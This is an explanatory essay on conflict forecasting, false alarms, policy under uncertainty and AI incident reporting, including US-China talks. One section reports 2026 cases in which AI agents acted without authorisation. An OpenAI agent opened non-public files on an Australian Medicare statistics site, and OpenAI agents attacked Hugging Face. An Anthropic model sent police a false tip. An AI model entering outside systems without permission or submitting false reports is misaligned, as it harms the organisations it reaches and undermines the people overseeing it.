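Researchers at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo run VIEWS, the Violence Early-Warning System, which publishes forecasts of how many people will die each month in fighting that involves at least one government. It makes forecasts for every country and, within Africa and the Middle East, also for squares about 55 kilometres across.

In an earlier VIEWS competition, teams tried to predict changes in the number of deaths. Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2024) report in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* that most of the teams' models did worse on common measures than a rule that always forecast no change. Even very sophisticated models tended to miss outbreaks of fighting in previously peaceful places.

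The no-change rule is hard to beat because most places are at peace and stay that way. The monthly records show no deaths from fighting in 87 per cent of cases for countries and 99 per cent for the smaller squares. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) explains how the usual way of training a model adds to the problem. Suppose a peaceful district has a 1 per cent chance of a battle that kills 100 people. A forecast of zero deaths will be wrong by 1 death on average, while a forecast of ten will be wrong by 10.8 (0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 90). A model trained to minimise this error will therefore forecast zero deaths every month, including the month a war starts. The paper suggests scoring the start of conflicts separately and giving models a large reward for predicting it.

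Hegre and colleagues tried another remedy: they asked 13 teams to give probabilities for a range of possible death tolls. An average forecast of 1.2 deaths could mean a 60 per cent chance of two deaths or a 1 per cent chance of 120, and only the second warns of a major outbreak. The teams submitted their forecasts for July 2024 to June 2025 before the period began, so nobody could have seen the outcomes, as *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024) notes.

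Models can also mispredict wars that are already under way. The model in *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) missed the spread of fighting in Mali and along the border between Sudan and South Sudan. It also raised false alarms in north-eastern Nigeria, where the army began a major offensive against the armed group Boko Haram in February 2015. The paper argues that such alarms may still identify places at risk, because the long-term danger in Nigeria never went away. That is plausible, but the same argument could excuse almost any false alarm. Researchers could test it by checking whether wrongly flagged places later had more violence than similar places that were not flagged.

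Language models can now forecast directly from news reports, without researchers coding each battle by hand. *From Newswire to Nexus* (2025) used them to predict escalation and de-escalation up to three months ahead, but found that accuracy differed considerably between the two. The eventual size of a war is also very uncertain. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) produced forecasts for three civil wars under way in 2008, and for hypothetical ones in the United States, China, India and Nigeria. The forecast ranges were very broad because a war can escalate at any point.

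In a 2017 article in *Science*, the political scientists Lars-Erik Cederman and Nils Weidmann urged researchers to lower their expectations of conflict forecasting. They thought it most promising over short periods and within limited areas, and doubted that more data and computing power would overcome the complexity of politics. Their caution applies even more strongly to risks from AI, because a model trained on civil wars since 1990 has no examples of war between nuclear-armed great powers.

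### How many alarms would be true?

Even an accurate warning system produces mostly false alarms if the event is rare. Suppose a crisis begins in 1 per cent of the months that analysts monitor. Their system detects 90 per cent of these crises and wrongly raises an alarm in 5 per cent of the other months. Over 10,000 months, it detects 90 of the 100 crises and raises 495 false alarms in the other 9,900 months. Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or about 15 per cent, are true.

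The table shows what happens if the same system monitors rarer or more common events.

| Share of months with a crisis | Crises detected in 10,000 months | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 9 | 500 | 2 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 90 | 495 | 15 per cent |
| 21 per cent | 1,890 | 395 | 83 per cent |

The last row uses a rate from *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection* (2026), which tested forecasts for Sudan, Ethiopia, Somalia, Myanmar and Ukraine. In 21 per cent of its 310 test cases, deaths rose more than 30 per cent above their recent level within two weeks. A system could therefore seem excellent in countries already at war but give mostly false alarms about relations between China and the United States, even if it distinguished crises from quiet months just as well.

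An alarm that is correct 15 per cent of the time is still informative, because it raises the estimated chance of a crisis from 1 to 15 per cent. Without an alarm, the chance falls to about 0.1 per cent.

Analysts could reduce false alarms by acting only when two systems both raise an alarm. If the systems made their errors independently, both would raise an alarm for 81 of the 100 crises and in about 25 of the quiet months, so about 77 per cent of their joint alarms would be true. But two systems that use the same news reports will often make the same mistakes, and if their alarms always matched, the second system would not remove any false alarms.

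### Slow recovery as a warning

Other methods look for fragility rather than for a particular event. In 2009, the ecologist Marten Scheffer and co-authors wrote in *Nature* that many different systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point. After a storm washes fertiliser into a lake, the water might clear within days if the lake is healthy, but take weeks if it is close to turning permanently murky.

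Suppose analysts measure how far relations between two governments are from normal each week, perhaps by counting hostile statements. A share φ of last week's deviation remains, and new events add random disturbances with variance σ². Once the variance has settled at a constant level V, it must satisfy

V = φ²V + σ², so V = σ²/(1−φ²).

If φ is 0.5, only 3 per cent of a disturbance to relations is left after five weeks, and the variance is 1.33σ². If φ rises to 0.9, 59 per cent is left after five weeks, and the variance is 5.26σ². Analysts could therefore watch for larger swings, and for each week's relations becoming more like the last week's, without needing to know what might set off the crisis.

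There is good evidence for this signal in nature. In an experiment published in 2011, Stephen Carpenter and colleagues gradually added predatory fish to a lake and found warning signs more than a year before its food web finished changing. The evidence from human systems is weaker. Vishwesha Guttal and colleagues reported in 2016 that the expected slowing of recovery did not occur before major stock market crashes, although prices did become more variable.

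Variability alone is a poor warning sign because it also rises when outside events become more severe. If typical disturbances double in size, σ² quadruples. The variance then rises from 1.33 to 5.33 times the original σ², even if φ stays at 0.5, meaning that relations recover as quickly as before. To distinguish larger disturbances from slower recovery, analysts need to estimate φ, which takes a lot of data. With 20 observations, an estimate of 0.5 is compatible with a true value anywhere between about 0.1 and 0.9.

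The signal also requires a system to approach its tipping point slowly compared with how quickly it recovers. If AI changed the military balance within months, the tipping point might come before anyone had enough observations to detect the signal. A big enough shock can also upset a system that was far from a tipping point. And a sudden shift in power can cause a preventive war without any gradual loss of stability, even if relations have been calm.

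### Internal and external causes

In *Toward a Geopolitical Crisis Observatory* (2026), the physicist Didier Sornette distinguishes crises caused by an outside shock from those that build up inside a system. He thinks the most important kind combines the two, with pressure building for a long time before a small incident sets off the crisis. Journalists who focus on the incident miss most of the cause.

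Researchers can estimate the internal part by measuring how much events trigger one another. As with failing institutions, if each hostile statement directly leads to n others on average, one original statement produces 1/(1−n) statements in total, including itself. That is 2 if n is 0.5 and 10 if n is 0.9. Activity caused by an outside shock dies away differently from activity sustained by people responding to one another, so the timing of events helps researchers distinguish the two.

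The estimate has to be precise near the dangerous end of the scale, because raising n from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the total from 10 to 20. Vladimir Filimonov and Sornette warned in 2015 that this kind of model can make a system look close to runaway when it isn't. For example, if a summit produces fifty statements in one day, a model with a steady rate of outside events may make it look as if the statements triggered one another.

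Sornette also describes how a crisis can happen before the usual measures of stability show a problem. Suppose a small state and a great power each shed half of any disturbance within a week, but the great power reacts to its small neighbour with four times the force. A disturbance of size 1 in the small state becomes 4 in the great power the next week, stays at 4 the week after, and then falls to 3 and 2. It would eventually disappear, but if a disturbance of 3 is enough to make the great power mobilise, it will have mobilised before then. An analyst watching for slower recovery would see no warning, because φ, the share of a disturbance that remains after a week, is 0.5 throughout. The South China Sea could be such a case.

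Sornette proposes that news organisations set up an observatory to follow these patterns in news, social media, markets and shipping. It would make conditional forecasts, such as which weaknesses a military strike would expose. This is a sensible aim, but he hasn't shown that the observatory would work. His main example is the 2026 crisis in the Strait of Hormuz. Writing during the crisis, he argues that an observatory would have noticed growing links between military and energy news beforehand. He gives no forecast made in advance, and no count of how often the same pattern appears without a crisis. He also cites reports that Chinese groups used AI and public data to follow American military operations in Iran. These suggest that outsiders can track aircraft and fuel, which is easier than measuring how fragile a political system is.

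A fair test would be to publish sealed forecasts and open them later, as Sornette's group did for financial bubbles from 2009.

An older attempt to score the fragility of the whole international system had mixed results. In *Systemic Risk in the International System* (2009), Ingo Piepers listed ten pairs of opponents between which he thought war was likely or could become likely, and scored how easily a war between each pair would set off the others. The United States and Iran got the highest score, 20. Russia and Ukraine got the lowest possible score, 9, as did China and Taiwan. Russia's war in Ukraine later drew in Western weapons, Iranian drones and North Korean troops, but it did not clearly start any of the other wars on the list. The score may therefore have been right about what it measured but missed other ways a war can spread.

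### What could governments watch?

An indicator is more useful if analysts can explain how the thing it measures leads to harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) maps several dangers step by step from their source to an event and then to its consequences. Indicators from an early step give more time to respond, but they also produce more false alarms because more can happen afterwards to prevent the harm.

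The table applies this idea to some of the risks from AI. None of these indicators has a track record of predicting conflict.

| Indicator | Mechanism | Who holds the data | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time before Chinese developers match a new American model | A growing gap could give the side behind a motive for preventive war | Anyone can compare released models, but only the developers know about the rest | The best models may be secret, and test scores don't measure military power |
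| A state disperses or hides its data centres | It may expect sabotage, or be preparing to build in secret | Satellite companies, electricity suppliers and intelligence agencies | Companies also move to find cheap land and power |
| Minutes that officers have to check a warning before an automated response | Less time to correct a mistake | Armed forces, which usually keep it secret | Officers may trust the machine and not use the time they have |
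| Share of hospitals or banks that depend on one foreign AI supplier | The supplier's government could threaten to cut them off | The organisations and their suppliers | A backup supplier may depend on the same data centres |
| Share of government revenue that comes from people's wages | Governments may need their citizens less | Finance ministries | A recession or tax reform can change it without any help from AI |
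| AI agents enter foreign government systems without permission | A government may mistake an accident for an attack | AI companies, and the organisations whose systems they entered | Reports may rise because companies are looking harder |

The most informative numbers are often the hardest to get. An army may hide how little time its officers have to make decisions, because an opponent could exploit that. Public indicators are easier to collect, but a government can manipulate them if it knows others are watching. It might build an empty data centre to look stronger, or delay releasing a model to look weaker.

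### What happened when AI agents entered government systems?

The last indicator in the table had an unplanned test in 2026, when AI agents that companies were training or evaluating took unauthorised actions on outside systems.

On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending opened non-public files on a government website for statistics from Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records. The company emailed the government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach.

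Documents released in November show how long each step took. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. OpenAI therefore took up to 55 days to find the breach and at least another 29 to report it, which it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. OpenAI's email went to an address for security tips from the public, where staff noticed it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and rated the incident's impact as low. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it on 19 September, nine days after the email and 93 days after the breach.

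The low rating was reasonable for the data involved, but an AI agent had entered a foreign government's system without anyone telling it to, and that mattered to people who were not concerned with Medicare statistics. An early-warning system therefore needs to send the same report to officials who are looking for different dangers. Sornette suggests measuring the delay between a problem's first detection at the edge of an organisation and its acknowledgement at the centre. Here the delay was at least 29 days for OpenAI and nine for the Australian government.

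Australia's own systems had not detected the breach. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that it "might not have been discovered" without the company's email (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). OpenAI found the breach only because it was reviewing old training incidents after its agents had hacked into Hugging Face, an American AI company (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026).

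Hugging Face, the target in that earlier case, did better. It disclosed the July attack within days, and OpenAI then traced the attack to its own agents, according to OpenAI's August technical report. Outsiders can sometimes notice an attempt too. The research laboratory Transluce recorded an unsuccessful attack on the US Department of Education's website by agents that apparently belonged to OpenAI, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*.

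Other cases took about as long to come to light as the one in Australia. On 18 July, an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). Their website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. Anthropic models also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department in May and August. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* reports that the company discovered its incidents in late September and considered their effects minimal.

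These cases did little harm, but a similar delay could be dangerous between rivals. If an American company's agent entered a Chinese military network and China found it first, Chinese officials would have to decide whether it was an accident or an attack. The American government might not know either. In RAND's Robot Insurgency games, players' advice depended heavily on who they thought was responsible. An explanation that took 84 days would come far too late in a crisis as short as the Cuban missile crisis.

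### Is the danger growing, or are companies looking harder?

OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of Mitiga, which sells security services, says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases between July and October, and that the total is probably over 80. He has a commercial interest in the problem seeming large, but companies do keep finding old cases. OpenAI's review goes back to November 2025.

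A graph of incidents by the date companies reported them would rise sharply in the autumn of 2026, even if agents had been misbehaving at the same rate all year. Researchers need to know when each incident happened and how many runs the company searched. If a company used the same method to search a million runs from January and a million similar runs from June, and found 10 incidents in the first set and 30 in the second, that would be evidence that the rate had changed.

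The false-alarm problem also applies to searches on this scale. A detector that wrongly flagged only one run in a million would produce 2,000 false alarms in a review of two billion runs. This may help explain why OpenAI wanted to check the facts before contacting anyone, though Kwon told the inquiry that the company had learned it was better to report early with partial information.

### Would faster reporting be enough?

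Existing reporting rules did little to reveal these incidents. In *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, the research organisation GovAI notes that the public learned of them from AI companies, the companies that were breached, independent researchers and government evaluators. Californian officials said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the European Union, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation.

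Governments have since asked for more. In October, the White House's Super Intelligence Force said AI developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put an official in charge of designing a reporting process, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). American security and standards agencies also published voluntary guidance. On 10 November, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that reporting would become mandatory, according to *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* (CNA). The recommendation his government accepted was only to "consider" mandatory reporting with a deadline, as quoted in *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). A British parliamentary committee listed mandatory incident reporting among ten gaps in regulation in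 *Guardrails for growth* (2026). At the end of November, companies were still deciding how, when and what to report, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

A duty to report immediately could have removed most of the 29 days between OpenAI recording the Medicare breach and sending its email. A direct line to the right officials could have removed most of the nine days after that. Neither would have shortened the 55 days before the company recorded the breach, more than half of the total. Reducing that delay would require AI companies to monitor their agents as they run, or the organisations those agents reach to detect them independently.

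A developer can see what its agent tried to do, but only those organisations' logs record what the agent did on their systems. According to the TechRadar article, organisations typically keep such logs for 90 days. If Services Australia, which runs the Medicare website, had followed that practice, it would have had six days left to save its records when OpenAI's email arrived.

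## How should governments act before the evidence is in?

The Collingridge dilemma comes from David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, a government can steer it easily but doesn't know what harm it will do, and by the time it knows, change is slow and expensive. One of his examples is the car. A British royal commission in the 1900s thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. Parliament could easily have restricted cars then, but it couldn't have foreseen smog, or suburbs that people can hardly leave without driving.

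Collingridge advised governments to prefer decisions they could correct, where a mistake would show up soon and be easy to fix, because he did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem. A hospital that rents an AI service by the year can reverse its decision fairly easily while it still has staff who can work without the service, but not after it dismisses them.

The Federation of American Scientists recommends asking whether the evidence about any AI proposal's risks and benefits will arrive before they are locked in, and whether anyone could collect it sooner. The answer depends on the danger. Tax records will show over several years whether governments are losing tax revenue from wages. But the first sign that AI can find a country's submarines might be a secret intelligence report, which could leave that country only weeks to respond.

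### The precautionary principle

The weak form of the precautionary principle lets governments act before they have proof. Governments agreed in the 1992 Rio Declaration that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. A government could use this principle to justify testing AI models for help with biological weapons before anyone has built such a weapon with AI.

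The strong form of the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. A group of scientists and campaigners took this position in the Wingspread Statement of 1998. On the strictest reading, no company could train a more capable AI model until it had shown that the model would be safe.

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids both action and inaction. Keeping a new drug off the market protects some patients from side effects, but others may die without it. Similarly, releasing a powerful AI model might help people attack computer networks, while blocking it might deprive defenders of a useful tool. Sunstein thinks the strong form seems to give clear advice only because people notice some of the risks and overlook the rest.

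The precautionary principle can be limited to cases where it gives clear advice. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner argued in 2006 that a government should choose the policy with the least bad worst outcome, but only when it has no reliable probabilities, cares little about the benefits it would give up, and faces unacceptable outcomes under the alternatives. AI clearly meets the first condition. The second is doubtful, because faster medical research would be a lot to give up. The third doesn't help a government choose if racing ahead and falling behind could both end in catastrophe.

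Another philosopher, Daniel Steel, replies that the precautionary principle also applies to precautions themselves. If the evidence that a pause would cause a war is as good as the evidence that it would prevent one, the principle can't justify the pause. This removes the contradiction Sunstein found, but a government still has to compare the two dangers.

Sunstein's objection doesn't defeat the weak form of the precautionary principle, but that form doesn't specify how much a government should spend or restrict. Sarma and colleagues give reasons for erring in each direction. If a government prepares for advanced AI twenty years too early, it still gains experts who can evaluate AI systems. If it prepares too late, the harm could be severe, and everyone will see that it failed to prepare. But the harms of too much caution are easy to miss. Badly designed rules can favour large companies that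 can afford the paperwork, and nobody can count the inventions that researchers never attempted.

### Comparing policies by regret

Robust decision-making is a method RAND researchers developed for choices under deep uncertainty. Analysts first agree with the people affected on their goals, their options and what they don't know. They then use a model to test each option in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, and look for the conditions in which a favoured option fails. They redesign that option to cope with those conditions and test it again.

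When RAND tested a Southern California water agency's plan against many possible futures, the plan failed mainly in those where the climate became drier, imported water ran short and less rain reached the groundwater. The agency could prepare for that combination without knowing how likely it was. This method is harder to apply to AI because hydrologists have good models of how water reaches a reservoir, but nobody has a comparable model of how AI affects relations between great powers.

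In a small invented example of this comparison, a government can wait for more evidence, prepare by hiring experts and building backup systems, or restrict AI development. The table gives the loss from each policy in three possible futures. A policy's regret in a given future is its loss minus the smallest loss from any of the policies in that future.

| Policy | Slow change | Fast but orderly change | Disruptive change | Largest regret |
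|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 10 | 100 | 65 |
| Prepare | 5 | 8 | 40 | 5 |
| Restrict | 30 | 30 | 35 | 30 |

If change is disruptive, the smallest possible loss is 35, so a government that waits has a regret of 65. Preparing never has a regret above 5, so it is the best choice by this measure. Under Gardiner's rule, the government would instead choose restriction, because the worst loss from restriction is 35, compared with 40 from preparing. Restriction would lead to a loss 5 smaller than preparing if change was disruptive, but 25 larger if it was slow.

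A government willing to use probabilities can work out how likely disruption must be to justify preparing for it. If slow and disruptive change are the only possibilities, and disruption has probability p, the expected loss is 100p from waiting and 5 + 35p from preparing. Preparing is better than waiting if p is above 5/65, or about 7.7 per cent. Restricting is better than preparing only if p is above about 83 per cent. People who accept the losses in the table should therefore agree to prepare, even if they disagree about whether the chance of disruption is 15 or 60 per cent.

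The result depends heavily on those losses. If restriction worked well enough to make the loss under disruptive change 5 rather than 35, the largest regrets would be 95 for waiting, 35 for preparing and 30 for restricting, so restricting would be best. The same is true whenever that loss is below 10. A restriction that only one country adopted might leave the loss near 35, because its rivals would carry on, while one that every leading country followed might reduce it to 5. A supporter and an opponent of restriction might therefore agree about how dangerous AI is and disagree only about whether other countries would comply.

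When policies are compared by their largest regret, a policy nobody would choose can also affect which of the others ranks first. If the loss from restricting under disruptive change is 12, preparing ranks first, with a largest regret of 28 against 30 for restricting. But if the government removes waiting from the list, restricting ranks first, with 25 against 28 for preparing, even though waiting had by far the largest regret. A small table like this is useful for finding out which assumption matters, but a government shouldn't adopt a policy just because it ranks first.

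### Plans with triggers

A government can prepare without committing to the same policy for decades by making an adaptive plan. It chooses a policy for now and writes down the assumptions behind it. For each assumption, it picks something to monitor, sets a trigger and plans how it would respond if the trigger were reached. It reviews the triggers as it learns more.

Britain's Environment Agency manages flood risk on the Thames this way. The agency monitors sea level and other conditions, and has until about 2040 to decide how to replace or improve the Thames Barrier by 2070. In 2023, it reviewed the plan and moved the deadline for raising some upstream defences from 2065 to 2050.

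A government has to set the trigger for a response early enough to leave time to carry it out. Suppose it wants a safeguard in place before AI can complete software projects that take a person two working weeks, or 80 hours. If the safeguard takes a year to build and the length of task AI can handle doubles every four months, that length will double three times in the year. The government should therefore start building when AI can handle 10-hour tasks. If it waited until AI could handle 80-hour projects, the safeguard would be a year late. By May 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, already past the 10-hour trigger. The comparison is rough, because METR's measure requires success only half the time and its tasks are tidier than real projects.

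Sarma and colleagues suggest two triggers for reconsidering plans that assume AGI is a long way off: AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, and AI systems substantially automating more than 50 per cent of AI research. The second trigger needs a stricter definition, because a company where AI writes most of the code but people choose the experiments could report 80 per cent or 20 per cent depending on how it measures automation.

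Governments should use different triggers for different policies. They should base security measures on what a model can do in tests, before its developer releases it. They can base help for workers on job losses and wages, as long as the legislature has already set up and funded the programmes. Research funding should continue steadily, because stopping and restarting it is expensive.

The same authors warn against "trip wires", thresholds that automatically trigger a response. AI has passed professional examinations and crossed other thresholds that once seemed remarkable, without any dramatic change in policy. People find it hard to specify a threshold in advance, argue about what it means once AI crosses it, and may need a response nobody planned. Between rivals, automatic responses also risk repeating 1914, when military plans left leaders little time to think.

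A trigger that only requires a meeting is easy to ignore. A government could make small, reversible steps automatic and leave large ones to judgement. For example, it could commit to consulting independent experts within three days of a trigger and publishing their advice within a month, while leaving any decision about a rival to people.

### When precaution makes things worse

Slowing AI development can shift relative power if only one country does it. If a country is eight months ahead and pauses for six while its rival continues at the same pace, its lead shrinks to two months. The smaller lead might calm a rival that was considering preventive war, but it would alarm the country that paused.

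On 20 November 2026, President Trump said the United States and China could set up safeguards together, but added that "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", his administration's term for AI.

When one state prepares to protect itself, it can also make another feel less safe, a problem political scientists call the security dilemma. On 16 November, three days before Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in foreign data centres. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that keeping a technological lead was America's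 best defence against dangerous Chinese models. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

Governments can reduce this problem by starting with preparations that threaten nobody. A hospital that can run without AI gives its country no advantage in an attack. Dispersed data centres and better missile defences are harder to interpret, so a government that builds them has more reason to explain itself to its rivals.

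False alarms also do harm. In 1976, the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu pandemic that never came, and stopped after some of them developed a rare nerve disorder. A 2009 study of American tornado warnings by Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms, presumably because people there took warnings less seriously. AI has had at least one warning of this kind. In 2019, OpenAI delayed releasing its full GPT-2 model because of possible misuse. When it released the model nine months later, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Officials can protect their credibility by starting with cheap measures and telling the public beforehand that most alarms will probably be false.

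The main reply to the worry about relative power is that countries can slow down together. Nuclear testing shows how this can fail and succeed. In 1958, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing without a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 with a large series of tests it had prepared in advance, and the United States did not resume atmospheric tests until the following April. In June 1963, President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as others did not. Within two months, the three governments had signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because those were harder to detect and the governments could not agree on inspections.

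A reciprocal pause in AI training depends on how quickly each side can catch the other cheating. If a country has an eight-month lead and would detect a breach within two months, it risks about two months of that lead by keeping its promise. If detection took ten months, it could fall behind. AI training is harder to observe than a nuclear explosion, so countries could start with short pauses, which limit what either side can lose while they improve their inspections.

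### Company pauses

A trigger needs both an observation agreed in advance and a review or action that must follow it. Most measures that AI companies and governments took in 2026 lack one or both.

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). In September, it paused training of its latest models after further incidents and said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). These pauses show that companies can pause training when they want to, even while competing with each other. But the companies paused after something had gone wrong, and they decided for themselves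 when it was safe to continue.

OpenAI came closer to a real trigger with GPT-6 Astra. Its safety framework already had a "Critical" level for dangerous cyber capabilities, which requires safeguards while a model is still in development. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level and paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. It later limited access to the model's full cyber capabilities. The trigger worked to some extent, because OpenAI had set the threshold beforehand and acted when Astra might have crossed it. Its weakness is that OpenAI wrote the rule, judged whether the model had crossed the threshold, and could rewrite the rule.

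Anthropic had already changed a rule of this kind. In February, it dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A company that expects to fall behind if it pauses has a strong reason to drop such a pledge before it has to act on it. Governments face the same problem of relative power.

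In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it, according to the news agency ANI. Evaluators inside a company could see problems months before the public does. For their findings to trigger a halt, the companies would also have to agree on which findings require one and who can enforce it.

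### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The White House was considering whether to make the framework binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials met the companies again on 3 December and set deadlines. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will monitor its models, including whether the models enter computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for these controls must be in place by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance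 by that date.

These deadlines make the accord more concrete than it was in September, but they do not require companies to act on any particular finding. If an auditor found in February that a model had broken into a government network, nothing in the announced timetable would require the company to stop using it. The dates are also in an awkward order. Auditors could start work a month before the minimum standards exist, and a board could hold its first review on the day its company adopts those standards.

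The simplest improvement would be to attach consequences to the events that companies are already going to monitor. For example, if a model enters an outside system without permission, its developer could be required to suspend that type of run until the auditor approves a fix. This would impose little burden in most cases and would not require the government to forecast when AGI will arrive.

Some politicians want to restrict AI without waiting for any trigger. In late November, US Representative Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to urgently pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump has said he opposes any "globalist regulation" of AI.

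### Talks between the United States and China

The US and Chinese governments held their first AI dialogue in September as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's visit to Washington later that month, they agreed to hold another round and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Xinhua announced in *Urgent* (2026). Their published texts are nearly identical, apart from the American use of "super intelligence" for AI. The White House promised the next exchange "by November", while Beijing promised it "in November", as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

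On 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, officials had still not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI. It is unclear whether officials also held a separate round of the dialogue that month, or whether the channel is working yet.

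The planned US-China AI incident channel could easily have a real trigger, because its purpose is to report particular events. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that one trigger might be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

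In 2026, an OpenAI agent opened files on a health website in Australia. If the website had been Chinese, Triolo's threshold would have required an alert and Chan's probably would not. Under Triolo's lower threshold, the two governments might exchange dozens of minor alerts a year and stop reading them carefully, while under Chan's they might never use the channel before a crisis. They could instead have technical staff exchange minor reports routinely, and alert senior officials only if an incident caused serious harm or involved a military system. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, says that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

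In a similar agreement in 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon. They could promise this because their armed forces controlled the weapons. Private companies run most of the leading AI systems, so Triolo thinks the United States and China first need domestic rules that make those companies report serious incidents. OpenAI took 84 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, and a hotline to Beijing would have been little use during that time.

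A communication channel also needs people willing to answer calls. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. An agreement could require each side to acknowledge an alert within an hour, and the two sides could check compliance with regular test calls.

Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, which is the most ambitious result from Shenzhen but also the vaguest. He first referred to "any military decisions" but later to major operations, a much narrower promise. VOA reports that the understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks. Neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

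Requiring human involvement may achieve little if the person has ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make. A useful rule would require a government to report within hours if its automated system fired on the other country's forces without a human order, and to stop using that type of system until it had explained the failure. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December and could at least put the understanding in writing there.

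## What would social scientists have to do differently?

Before two governments write down an understanding about military AI, each needs some idea of how the other will interpret it. Scholars of international relations (IR) study such questions and have written about AI for longer than many people realise. But they publish slowly and see little of what companies and intelligence agencies know. They also disagree about whether their theories still apply.

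### What the field studies now

In *AI Technologies and International Relations* (2024), Ingvild Bode of the University of Southern Denmark sorts the research into four established themes: whether AI will upset the balance of power, how governments could regulate it, how states use it to spread disinformation, and which decisions people can ethically leave to machines.

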